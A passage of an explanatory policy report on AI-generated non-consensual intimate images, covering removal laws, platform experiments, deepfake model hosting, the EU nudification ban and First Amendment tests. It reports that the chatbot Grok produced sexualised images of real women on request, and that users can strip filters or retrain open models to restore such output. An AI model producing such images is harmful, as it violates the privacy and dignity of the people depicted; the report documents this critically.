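Content ID's low dispute rate is also a poor forecast, because owners chose to monetise more than 90% of their claims in 2025. Most of the claimed videos therefore stayed online, and the uploaders lost only advertising money. That compromise isn't available for a fake nude. The web form is probably a better comparison because it usually leads to removal, and its dispute rate was about 19 times as high.

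The DMCA's record on mistaken removals seems most relevant to the NO FAKES bill. A realistic replica of a politician may be a fraud, a licensed advertisement or a parody, much as a film clip may be piracy, a licensed extract or a review. The bill's counter-notification process and penalties for false notices resemble those of the DMCA. Under the DMCA, very few people whose material is removed file a counter-notification, and the penalties do not apply to senders who are merely careless. Intimate images have fewer lawful uses to protect, so a platform can remove them quickly with less risk to public debate.

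## Tests of removal duties for intimate images

Before May 2026, an American woman who wanted a fake nude of herself taken down usually had to rely on the platform's own rules, because she rarely owned the copyright. A 2024 experiment compared how X handled reports under its own rules with how it handled copyright notices about the same pictures.

### One set of images, two kinds of report

For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei and colleagues used an image generator to make nude pictures of five women who do not exist. They ran each face through facial recognition software and reverse image searches to make sure it matched no real person. They opened ten X accounts and posted all five pictures from each, making 50 posts.

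The researchers waited at least ten days in case X found the pictures itself. They then reported 25 posts as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement, in similar words. The copyright reports replaced "This is a photo of me" with "I own the copyright to this photo" and added the legal statements such notices require.

X removed all 25 posts in the copyright group within 25 hours, after about 20 hours on average, and temporarily suspended the five accounts that posted them. In the nudity group, it removed no posts for three weeks and took no action against the accounts, although its policy called for immediately and permanently suspending anyone who originally posts such material.

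Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. X removed all the copies of a given picture within minutes of one another, so the 25 copyright reports are more like five separate decisions. Even counted that way, if both kinds of report were equally likely to succeed, five successes out of five for one kind and none out of five for the other would occur less than 1% of the time.

Legal pressure probably explains most of the difference, because X had more reason to fear a lawsuit over copyright than over its users' intimate images. But the nudity form, unlike the copyright form, required official ID, which an invented woman cannot have, so X may have disregarded those reports partly for that reason. X never told the researchers that ID was missing, although it had asked for more information when they tested a shorter copyright notice.

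The experiment covers only X, in one year and under one owner. X allows consensual adult nudity, so its staff could not remove every nude picture on sight, as a stricter platform might. The posts also had only about eight views each, and a company that deals with popular posts first might have acted sooner on a fake that was spreading. We therefore can't infer from the result how other platforms treated victims in 2024, or how X treats them now that ignoring a valid request can lead to a fine.

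### The first months of the 48-hour duty

Platforms had to have a removal process in place by 19 May 2026. Indicator looked for one on 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline. By the last check, it had found some way to report synthetic intimate images on all of them except Apple's App Store.

Some of these routes were hard to find. Bluesky placed its option under "Adult content" and did not appear to accept reports from people without an account, although the FTC advises platforms to accept them. A pupil whose classmate posts a fake nude of her on a network may well have no account there. A Cornell Tech student also found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the platforms' free forms down the search results.

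The FTC (2026) sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Apple, Meta and X, before the deadline and opened a website for complaints. In the week of the deadline, it warned 12 nudification sites that they appeared to have no removal process. It did not publish their names, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The FTC letter gave each company 48 hours to contact it about its plans.

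A missing process is the easiest breach to prove, since an investigator only has to look for a form. To prove a missed deadline, the FTC needs evidence that the request was valid and evidence of when the platform received it. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published on 23 September, still invited victims to send such evidence. Searches turn up no FTC case against a platform under the Act, though the agency could be investigating without announcing it.

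Searches also found no measurements of how quickly platforms now remove images. Indicator tested the forms but not how platforms responded to them. Repeating the X experiment would require researchers to make a false statement in every request, because the Act protects identifiable people who did not consent. An invented woman is not identifiable, and a volunteer would have consented.

Platforms' own records are a better source. A company that follows the FTC's advice to give each request a tracking number can work out its median and longest removal times, and how many requests it refuses. Charities that send requests on victims' behalf could keep similar records as a check on the companies' figures.

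Criminal prosecutions have produced more results so far. In April 2026 an Ohio man, James Strahler, became the first person convicted under the Act. He had installed more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a court sentenced him to 15 years in September. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The Act's maximum for publishing such images is three years, so most of the sentence must be for the other crimes.

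In May prosecutors charged two more men, who are presumed innocent unless convicted. *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, alleges that one of them published at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, and that his material drew millions of views. The other allegedly targeted about 50 women, including private individuals. One of his albums used graduation pictures from a school yearbook, according to Beck's review of the cases for the newsletter Court Watch.

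The government has also used the Act against whole sites. In June it seized two domain names under which a site published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. Italian police had reported the site, and French police arrested a man in Nice, according to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey. A seizure can work against a site that ignores victims, and the women don't have to send requests. But it requires a judge's warrant and, in this case, investigators in three countries. Beck doubts that the Act will do as much against isolated abuse by former partners and classmates, which is much closer to the pupil's case.

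### Activity elsewhere after a large site closed

MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. A week earlier, the House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president had indicated he would sign. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) examined whether people shared fewer such images elsewhere after these two events.

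The study uses weekly counts of posts between November 2024 and September 2025 on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and on two pornography sites, called A and B to avoid sending them visitors. Platforms' duty to remove images within 48 hours began eight months after the data end. The study therefore tests the effects of the threat of prosecution and the closure of a site, not the effect of the removal duty.

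To estimate what would have happened without the two events, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used a method called synthetic control. For the section of site A devoted to fakes, it works like this:

1. Count the weekly posts in the site's other sections, which hold other kinds of sexual content.
2. Give each of those sections a weight between 0 and 1, with all the weights adding up to 1. Choose the weights so that the weighted average follows the fakes section as closely as possible before 28 April, the day of the House vote.
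3. Keep the weights fixed and calculate the same average for the 23 weeks after the vote. This is the predicted number of posts.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual number.
5. Repeat the exercise for every other section, as if the events had affected that one instead. If the fakes section strays furthest from its prediction, relative to how well the prediction fitted before the vote, chance becomes a less likely explanation.

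The p-value is the section's rank divided by the number of sections in the comparison. Site A had 27 sections, so the section ranked first has a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037, the lowest possible there.

| Site and section | Weekly posts compared with the prediction | p-value | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, fakes | +737 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
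| B, "Fakes" | +17 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
| B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Relative to each section's average for the year, the rise is about a half on site A, a ninth in the "AI-generated" section of site B and a third on 4chan. Site A also gained 111 more newly active contributors a week than predicted, and the "AI-generated" section gained 11 more. The changes in the other two sections of site B were not significant.

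The 4chan figure is the largest but not the most reliable. With only ten boards to compare, the p-value cannot fall below 0.1, even if the board ranks first. An incident had also taken 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the board and found that 86% asked for synthetic sexual images. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals. Posters often described them as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

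On site A, activity began to diverge from the prediction in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. Some users may have anticipated the law, but a British deadline for platforms to assess the risk of illegal content also fell on 16 March. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro started their calculation from that date instead, they found a similar rise of 763 posts a week. This suggests the increase is real but doesn't identify its cause.

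They interpret the results mainly as displacement, with users moving to other sites instead of stopping. They point out that MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. But MrDeepfakes seems too small to explain the whole rise. An earlier study they cite counted 48,734 posts there, or about 130 a week over seven years. Even if all of those posts had moved to site A, they would account for less than a fifth of the increase, unless MrDeepfakes had become much busier towards the end.

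Better generators may explain more of the growth. AI-made pornography would probably have grown faster than other kinds in 2025 even without a new law, and a prediction based on the other kinds cannot account for that. The same growth could also hide a real deterrent effect. On site B, the "AI-generated" section can include pictures of people who do not exist. Users there also choose their own tags, so some may have stopped tagging their posts as "Celebrities". The study is good evidence that sharing on these sites did not collapse, but weak evidence that the law or the closure increased it.

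The three sites also differ in how they treat removal requests. Site A offers no way to request removal and does not appear to honour copyright or TAKE IT DOWN requests, and its infrastructure seems to be in Belize. Site B seems to comply with requests in general and lists more than 700 people and companies whose material it will not host. On 4chan, posts disappear within days, often before anyone could act on a notice, though other users may have saved the picture by then. The 48-hour removal deadline, which came later, could help a victim on site B but would do little on 4chan and probably nothing on site A.

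### Finding copies of a known image

The same picture often appears in many places, and removing one copy does not automatically remove the others. Before their main experiment, Qiwei and colleagues reported one of two identical posts to X for copyright infringement. The other stayed up, even when the same account had posted both.

Platforms can find copies by hash matching, which comes in two kinds. An exact hash, the kind Content Credentials use, almost never matches two different files, but it changes completely if someone resizes the picture or saves it with slightly more compression.

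A perceptual hash records roughly what a picture looks like. In one simple version, a program shrinks the picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares and writes a 1 for each square lighter than the average and a 0 for the rest. Compression changes few of these 64 bits. The program treats two pictures as copies if, for example, no more than ten bits differ. A heavy crop shifts everything on the grid and can change far more than ten bits.

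Looser matching catches more edited copies but wrongly flags more unrelated pictures. If the fingerprint bits of unrelated pictures were as random as coin tosses, two of these pictures would agree this closely about once in 100 million comparisons. But a platform compares each upload with its whole database, so with a million fingerprints stored, about one innocent upload in a hundred would match something. Longer fingerprints greatly reduce the problem, and a person can check a match before the platform deletes anything.

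An exact hash is probably enough to find the "known identical copies" that the American law covers. British platforms will generally need a perceptual hash, because they must also deal with content that is "substantially the same".

StopNCII lets adults guard against the sharing of an image before anyone has posted it. It computes the image's fingerprint on the person's own device and sends only that to participating platforms, so nobody at the service sees the picture. Qiwei and colleagues call this a partial solution, because people can edit an image and upload it again without triggering a match.

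Neither kind of hash matches a newly generated fake. If the pupil's classmate runs her yearbook photograph through the tool again, the new image may have a different pose and background, and so a different grid of light and dark squares. This file is new to the platform, so it is not a "known" copy under the American law, and the pupil has to find it and send another request. It might not count as "substantially the same" in the UK either, since that phrase more naturally describes an edited picture than a second picture of the same person.

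### Removal speed and the supply of new fakes

The number of fakes of one person online at any moment depends on how fast new ones appear and how long each stays up. If both are steady, then on average:

fakes online = new fakes per day × days each one stays online

If five new fakes are posted each week and each stays online for five days, about 3.6 are online at any time. If better tools raise the number posted to fifty a week and nothing else changes, about 36 are online at any time.

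The time online includes the days before anyone reports the image. The table assumes that the victim takes three days to find each fake and reports it at once, and that the platform then takes the full time allowed, which is two days in the United States and two hours for such complaints in India.

| New fakes per week | Time to find each one | Time to remove it | Fakes online |
|---|---|---|---|
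| 5 | 3 days | 2 days | 3.6 |
| 5 | 3 days | 2 hours | 2.2 |
| 50 | 3 days | 2 days | 36 |
| 50 | 3 days | 2 hours | 22 |
| 50 | 10 hours | 2 hours | 3.6 |

A deadline 24 times as short reduces the number of fakes online by only 38%, because finding each one still takes three days. To cancel out a tenfold rise in supply, someone would have to find and remove each fake within half a day. The victim's workload also rises with supply. At ten minutes a request, fifty fakes a week would take her more than eight hours.

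Fakes that nobody reports can matter more than the removal deadline. Indicator notes that much of this material circulates through disappearing messages in private groups, where victims cannot see it. If five new fakes appear each week, and one in five goes unnoticed and stays up for 90 days, about 16 are online at any time and the victim doesn't know about 13 of them. Removing reported images faster doesn't help with those 13, but hash matching can if they are copies of an image she has already reported.

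People may also re-upload a fake after the platform removes it. If half of all removals, including removals of re-uploads, lead to a new upload, the supply of fakes and the number online both double. A stay-down duty prevents this when the uploader reuses the same file, but not when they generate a new one.

The supply figures are invented, but a single offender can produce many images. Prosecutors say Strahler posted more than 700 to one abuse site. The model also counts images rather than harm. If a victim's whole school has seen one fake, she may not suffer ten times as much from ten fakes, and removing the only copy may matter a great deal to her.

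Views are also spread unevenly over time. If a fake gets half of its remaining views each day, removing it after one day prevents half of its total views, while removing it after five days prevents only 3%. This pattern fits a post in a social media feed. A picture that turns up whenever an employer searches for a woman's name can keep attracting viewers for years, so removing it late is still worthwhile.

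### The dispute over speed and mistaken removals

Survivors' advocates want fast removal because people can save and repost an image as long as it is up. Qiwei and colleagues write that a victim often learns of the image from a friend or a stranger, looks for a way to report it, and then waits days, weeks or months for an answer that may never come. They cite research in which attention to online content peaked within 30 hours, so even a platform that meets the 48-hour deadline may act after most people have looked. In *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), NCOSE, an American group that campaigned for the law, calls for strong and continuing enforcement for survivors' sake.

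Critics think the same deadline will lead platforms to delete lawful material. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Indicator that short deadlines, large fines and immunity for good-faith mistakes encourage platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". The Act also gives uploaders no counter-notice process. Pfefferkorn worries most about false requests against trans people, sex workers who publish their own images, and political speech that the government dislikes. President Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online".

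There are no published counts of wrongful removals under the Act to settle this. Much of the disagreement, though, comes down to how the harm of a wrong removal compares with the harm of a wrong refusal. Let *w* be the harm from removing a lawful image and *h* the harm from leaving an abusive one online. Removal does less harm on average if the chance that the request is valid is greater than:

*w* / (*w* + *h*)

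If leaving up an abusive image is ten times as harmful as removing a lawful one, platforms should act on any request with more than about a 9% chance of being valid. Under the invented figures from the earlier comparison of laws, a platform that considers only fines might delete an image when that chance is only about 2%. The two standards differ only for requests with a 2% to 9% chance of being valid, which are very likely to be false, so for most private images the incentive to delete does little harm.

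A wrong removal does more harm to a performer who lives on the income from her images. If it does half as much harm as a wrong refusal, the threshold for removal rises to a 33% chance that the request is valid, and a platform that deletes at 2% will make many bad decisions. Her rivals or harassers can exploit this by sending a false request for every picture she posts. Platforms have even more reason for caution when someone uses the Act against a political video with no intimate content. The law does not cover such a video, and a platform can usually see that in seconds, so a shorter deadline does not justify deleting it.

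A right of appeal after removal would correct some of these mistakes. The performer could show the platform, in confidence, that she is the person in the picture and agreed to publish it. A penalty for knowingly false requests would deter some of the people who target her. Neither change would require a longer deadline or delay help for victims, so advocates for survivors could accept both.

Stricter identity checks are a worse compromise. They would stop some impostors, but a 15-year-old may have no official ID, and a woman whose privacy has just been violated may not want to send hers to the company hosting the image.

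Pfefferkorn also expects platforms close to the administration, particularly X, to face little consequence because of political favouritism. Only the FTC can enforce the removal duty, so a victim has no other way under the Act to make a favoured platform comply. There are no known cases, so nobody can tell yet whether she is right. The FTC could make its decisions easier to check by publishing how many complaints it receives about each platform and what it does about them.

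## The supply of tools and duties on those who make or host them

Anyone with a working generator can replace a fake soon after a platform removes it, so some governments have turned to the companies that build, host, advertise and sell the generators. How much this can achieve depends on where abusive images come from and how easily their makers can find another tool.

### Public models of real people

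Someone who wants many fakes of the same woman can train a small add-on file, known as an adapter, on photographs of her. Anyone who loads the file into a suitable open-weight image model can then generate new pictures of her. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the adapters and other altered models published on two large hosting sites, one specialising in image models and the other hosting AI models of every kind. They used only the models' names, tags, descriptions and download counts, and generated no images.

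Researchers found 34,439 models on the specialist site that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Users downloaded these models 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024, an average of about 430 times each. Not all the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Making an adapter takes only a few photographs and no specialist equipment, so a pupil with a public social media account could be a target.

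The researchers also labelled by hand 15,349 altered versions of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 of them (14%) were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted women. The share meant to depict a real person was 7% for Stable Diffusion but 29% for Flux, the newer family, released in August 2024. By December 2024, 44% of the Flux adapters on the specialist site depicted real people.

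These figures count tools rather than abusive images, and one download can produce any number of images. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models also had the tag "sexy", and some users presumably wanted non-sexual images. But the tags probably understate sexual use, because the site prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags.

A few uploaders and models account for much of the activity. The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts. One account uploaded 975 of them, while half the accounts uploaded only one model each. I calculate from the published counts that the 100 most popular models received about a tenth of all downloads. A host could therefore make some progress by checking its busiest uploaders and most popular models first.

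Rules alone did not keep such models off the sites. The general host already banned content published without the consent of the people shown, but it still hosted almost 200 of the models. The specialist host restricted the sample pictures used to advertise models but did not clearly prohibit the models themselves.

### What developers leave in a model

How much work an abuser has to do depends partly on what the original model learned in training. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI, the developer, trained the first on loosely filtered web data that included pornography. It filtered adult content out of the data for the second, and did not disclose how it treated such content for the third, SDXL.

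The table shows how many altered versions of each generation people had published on the specialist host. The non-sexual figures follow from the reported ratios.

| Generation | Sexual versions | Non-sexual versions | Sexual versions per 100 non-sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | About 76,000 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | About 900 | 20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | About 28,000 | 69 |

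The second generation had 99.5% fewer sexual versions than the first, but this overstates the effect of filtering, because people made few versions of it for any purpose. The number of sexual versions relative to non-sexual ones fell by about 60%. Filtering may have caused some of this unpopularity, since users complained that the model handled celebrities and artists poorly, as well as nudity. Users could also keep using the first generation. A developer can therefore make its own model much less useful for abuse without reducing the total supply of such tools by nearly as much.

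Kamachee and colleagues see the same pattern emerging in video. They searched forums and hosting sites for ten popular open-weight video generators and found that one model family accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on the specialist host. But it also accounted for 91% of the non-sexual videos there, so its lead mostly reflects its general popularity. The counts include all sexual material, including videos of people who do not exist.

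Developers disclose little about what they do to prevent this. Only one of the ten technical reports mentioned filtering sexual material out of the training data, in a single sentence. None described training the finished model to suppress such output, or testing whether users could restore the ability with further training. The developers may have done more than they reported, but outsiders cannot check.

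Some safeguards last longer than others once a model is public. A user can leave out a separate filter program as easily as a separate watermarking program. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, because the user has to train the model on the kind of material that was removed. Kamachee and colleagues also cite a method of removing sexual content from a trained model that withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining. Someone with enough time and skill can still undo these safeguards, as they can with watermarks stored in a model's weights.

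### Grok on X

To make and spread a fake nude, an abuser used to have to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and post it somewhere else. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how the chatbot Grok combined these steps. In December 2025 its developer, xAI, which Elon Musk owns along with X, introduced image editing. Users of X could ask Grok in a public reply to alter a photograph of a woman, and it would post the result in the same thread.

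Ding and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Grok was producing more than 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted 7,751 in one hour on 8 January 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made millions in the weeks after the launch. At 6,700 an hour, two million images would take about 12 days, so the estimates are compatible if output stayed near its peak for a couple of weeks. Many of the images counted showed women in bikinis rather than nude.

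X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers on 9 January. Journalists found that non-subscribers could still use the same model elsewhere, including on Grok's own website and app. On 14 January X announced technical restrictions meant to stop users from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act early in the year.

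The restrictions did not end the abuse. Between 19 February and 27 March, Fontana and colleagues sampled Grok's public conversations at random times. X had refused their request for research access, so they used ten accounts they had created. They could analyse 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 Grok had produced a sexualised image of a real person at a user's request.

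That is 3.05% of the conversations, or 2.94% excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Without a comparable sample from before the restrictions, it is impossible to tell how much they helped. About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. The researchers classed 23% as private individuals, but this figure is rough because the program that sorted targets by public role was right only about half the time.

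Removal after notice could not have kept pace with Grok in early January, even if the American 48-hour rule had already applied. At its peak rate, Grok would have made about 372,000 images in 48 hours. If each removal request took ten minutes, the victims would have needed nearly 1,300 hours to report one hour's output at that rate. They would have shared this work, and the peak did not last. But each woman first had to find the images of herself, and any user could request another within seconds.

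A company in this position can act without waiting for notices because it receives every request before the image exists. A single change to its system can block thousands of images. It also knows which accounts are making the requests, and in the sample from February and March, nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. Notice and takedown suits a platform that may know nothing about an image until someone complains, but here the company's own chatbot had made and posted it.

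### The European ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has required companies to prevent such images instead of only removing them. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announces a prohibition on AI-generated non-consensual intimate content and child sexual abuse material. The text, which Jarovsky quotes, bans selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without consent. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". For child sexual abuse material, the only exception is for conduct that national law permits, such as police work.

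A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to make this material. A provider with no such intention can still break it if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material.

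The ban on use probably does not cover the pupil's classmate, because his activity is private, though criminal law may still apply to him. The ban would help a pupil in Europe mainly by stopping companies from offering her classmate the tool.

The recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explain the safeguards test. Possible measures include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse, and acting on reports. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report. One user getting past the filters therefore does not prove a breach, but a provider that ignores repeated reports of the same method would have a weak defence.

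Grok in early January seems likely to meet this test, since thousands of users got similar results simply by asking, but the ban would not cover all of those results. The recitals exclude partial nudity that leaves the intimate parts covered, so a fake of a woman in an opaque bikini would not breach the ban, although requests for bikinis were a large part of the scandal. The 3% that Fontana and colleagues measured is also not a rate of illegal output, because their definition included sexualised outfits and poses that the ban may not cover.

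In another respect, the ban covers more than the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers an image only if the image as a whole passes for authentic. Under the EU's recitals, it is enough that the person's face, voice or body appears credibly, even if the setting is absurd or the body is someone else's or invented. The ban also has no exception for images labelled "AI-generated". Medical tools and clothing apps can remain lawful if they expose no intimate parts or have the person's explicit consent. A tool designed to make nude images must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent, so a box where the user declares "she agreed" would probably not be enough.

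It is less certain how far the ban applies to open-weight models. The ban, like the marking duty, covers AI systems, so someone who publishes only a model's weights may fall outside it. The recitals mention open-source releases and say that a provider's corrective measures should be reasonable given how it distributed the system. A developer cannot fix copies already downloaded, so the measures it takes before release matter most.

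A developer's liability may depend largely on what counts as "significant technical modification". Deleting a separate filter takes little skill, so a developer that relied on one could still be liable. A developer that had filtered its training data could argue more convincingly that users must retrain the model to abuse it. Adapters complicate this argument because one skilled person does the retraining and everyone else only loads a file. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

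Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. As with the labelling fines, the limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized firms. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, and a nudification business with a turnover of €2 million up to €140,000. The larger fine gives a company like xAI a strong reason to maintain its safeguards, but the smaller one may do little to deter an anonymous owner outside Europe.

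Few American laws place duties on the makers of these tools. Ding and colleagues examined 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that only five explicitly dealt with technology companies or tools, and some of those covered only platforms. Arkansas allows its attorney general to sue the provider of an image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards, which resembles the EU's test. Tennessee's law concerns tools designed to make the prohibited material, so it would be harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Minnesota has since banned services that let people nudify images.

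### Hosts, app stores, advertisers and payment firms

An anonymous operator still depends on well-known companies. Ding and colleagues cite an Indicator audit of 85 nudification sites, which found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them and that 53 let users sign in with a Google account. These companies could withdraw their services without knowing who owns a site. They have sometimes done so, and researchers have tracked a few of the results.

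Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. They labelled a sample by hand and used software to classify the rest. On 4chan, users mostly exchanged models, adapters and advice for making images on their own computers, while Reddit had more promotion of commercial apps. Their results help show what happened after two of the measures in the table.

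| Measure | What fell | What moved or remained |
|---|---|---|
| The specialist host banned models of real people in May 2025 | Supply on the site that had carried most of them | Users re-uploaded more than 5,000 models to the general host |
| A nudification app changed the terms of its rewards scheme in October 2025 | Mentions of that app on Reddit | Some users switched to other apps |
| Apple and Google removed dozens of nudification apps after press reports | Listings in the two stores | Use of the same services through websites is unknown |
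| A service provider cut off MrDeepfakes in May 2025 | The site closed | Sharing on other sites did not collapse |

The specialist host acted under pressure from payment companies as well as new laws. The 5,000 re-uploaded models equal at most 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on the specialist host, so the ban probably removed most of the models from easy public view. But users may have saved the most popular ones first, and other copies circulate through file-sharing services. The general host also left some of the re-uploaded models online for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

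Medeiros and colleagues found that discussion of tools on 4chan rose in July and August, and suggest that it may have moved there after the host's ban. Their data begin in June, after the ban, so they don't show how much discussion there was before it. The rise was also brief, which would be surprising if 4chan had permanently replaced the host.

A host's ban can also remove lawful material. A rule against all models of real people is easy to apply, but it blocks a digital replica that an actor has agreed to and a model that a satirist wants to use to draw a president. A host could instead allow models whose uploaders can prove consent, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest, though that would not help the satirist.

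App stores have more control over what they offer because they review apps and take a share of the revenue. In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could show women nude or in minimal clothing. Ding and colleagues report the group's estimate that people had downloaded these apps 705 million times and spent $117 million on them, or about 17 cents a download. Many of these people may have wanted an ordinary photo editor or face-swapping app, so the download total is a better measure of how many people already had a capable tool than of how many misused one.

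App stores can also pressure large companies. NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok over sexualised deepfakes. This could matter more to xAI than the removal of individual images, because it put the whole app's distribution at risk.

Advertising brings in people who might not have looked for a nudification tool. 404 Media and Indicator have documented thousands of advertisements for such apps on Instagram, according to Ding and colleagues. In September 2023 the research firm Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 providers. Referral links to such services had multiplied over the previous year. An advertising company can review a paid advertisement before anyone sees it, and refusing one does not delete a user's own speech.

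Many nudification apps also get their customers to advertise them. On the Reddit forums, two-thirds of the users who mentioned a commercial app also posted a referral link, which could earn them free credits. After the most-mentioned app reserved the right to cancel these rewards, mentions of it fell sharply, and many of the remaining mentions were complaints about lost credits. This suggests that ending the rewards can reduce promotion, but it gives little indication of how many images people went on to make.

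Payment firms could make these rewards and subscriptions less profitable. Forty-seven state attorneys general asked card companies and payment services in 2025 to cut off sellers of deepfake tools, and asked search engines to stop directing people to them. Some sellers also accept cryptocurrency, but a casual customer may not have any.

### Casual and determined users

Duties on tools cannot stop someone who already has a suitable model on his computer. Kamachee and colleagues argue that they are still worthwhile because small obstacles deter casual users. They compare the problem to piracy, citing a study that found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison is imperfect because a person who cannot find a pirated film can buy it, but there is no lawful version of a fake nude of a classmate. A casual user might give up altogether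 or try harder.

The forum data give some support to the idea that many people would give up if they lost access to an app. Medeiros and colleagues counted 26,523 requests on 4chan for images or tools. Only 983 (3.7%) received a reply that supplied one. The true rate may be higher, because their software could miss replies that did not clearly refer to the request. Even so, people who lose access cannot count on strangers to make the images for them.

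Some people learn to make synthetic images themselves. Among the users who posted under a name, 71 began sharing generated images during the study after first taking part in other ways. Of these, 40 had previously interacted with someone who taught others how to make them. This suggests that casual users can become determined ones, and that removing public guides, as well as apps, may be useful. It does not prove that the teaching caused the change, because people who already planned to make images would be more likely to seek advice.

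The Grok sample gives a rough idea of how much casual users contribute. Of the 839 people behind the confirmed cases, 669 appeared only once. An obstacle that stopped all of them and none of the repeat users would reduce the number of people making such images by 80% and the number of cases by 44%.

That calculation probably overstates the casual share, because someone who appears once in a sample may have made many other images. By then, X also let only paying subscribers send requests to the Grok account, so these users may have been more committed than those in December. The number of people making images still matters to victims, because one fake can do great harm to a pupil even if a repeat offender elsewhere makes hundreds.

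A ban will deter few casual users if it leaves many alternatives easy to find. Medeiros and colleagues identified 54 commercial nudification apps on Reddit alone. Suppose a casual user tries three apps at random and then gives up. He has about a 49% chance of finding one that works if regulators and app stores have disabled 80% of the apps, and about a 14% chance if they have disabled 95%. Advertising and search results can raise these odds by directing him to the apps that remain.

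Such obstacles seem especially likely to stop schoolchildren. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports of pupils using nudification tools on classmates at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 known victims. Many of these pupils probably have little technical skill and would struggle to set up a model at home. The most useful duty for protecting their classmates may therefore be one that prevents these pupils from getting a working app.

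## How courts have treated compelled labels and compelled removal

American judges have blocked several laws on election deepfakes, including some that let people comply by adding a label. They have been more willing to uphold laws against sharing intimate images without consent.

### The tests American courts apply

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government, not private companies. A platform can label or delete a lawful video under its own rules, but a law that orders it to do so may be unconstitutional. The outcome often depends on which test the court applies.

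A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message, as a ban on AI-made videos of candidates does. Courts presume such a law is invalid and apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it. Lies get this protection too, because in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court refused to treat false speech as a general exception. Narrower exceptions, such as defamation and fraud, remain.

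The government can also violate the First Amendment by forcing people to speak. Outside commerce, courts may apply strict scrutiny even if the compelled statement is a plain fact.

Businesses have less protection when they describe what they sell. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's goods or services if the rule is reasonably linked to an interest such as preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. A federal appeals court blocked a San Francisco health warning partly because it would have filled 20% of an advertisement.

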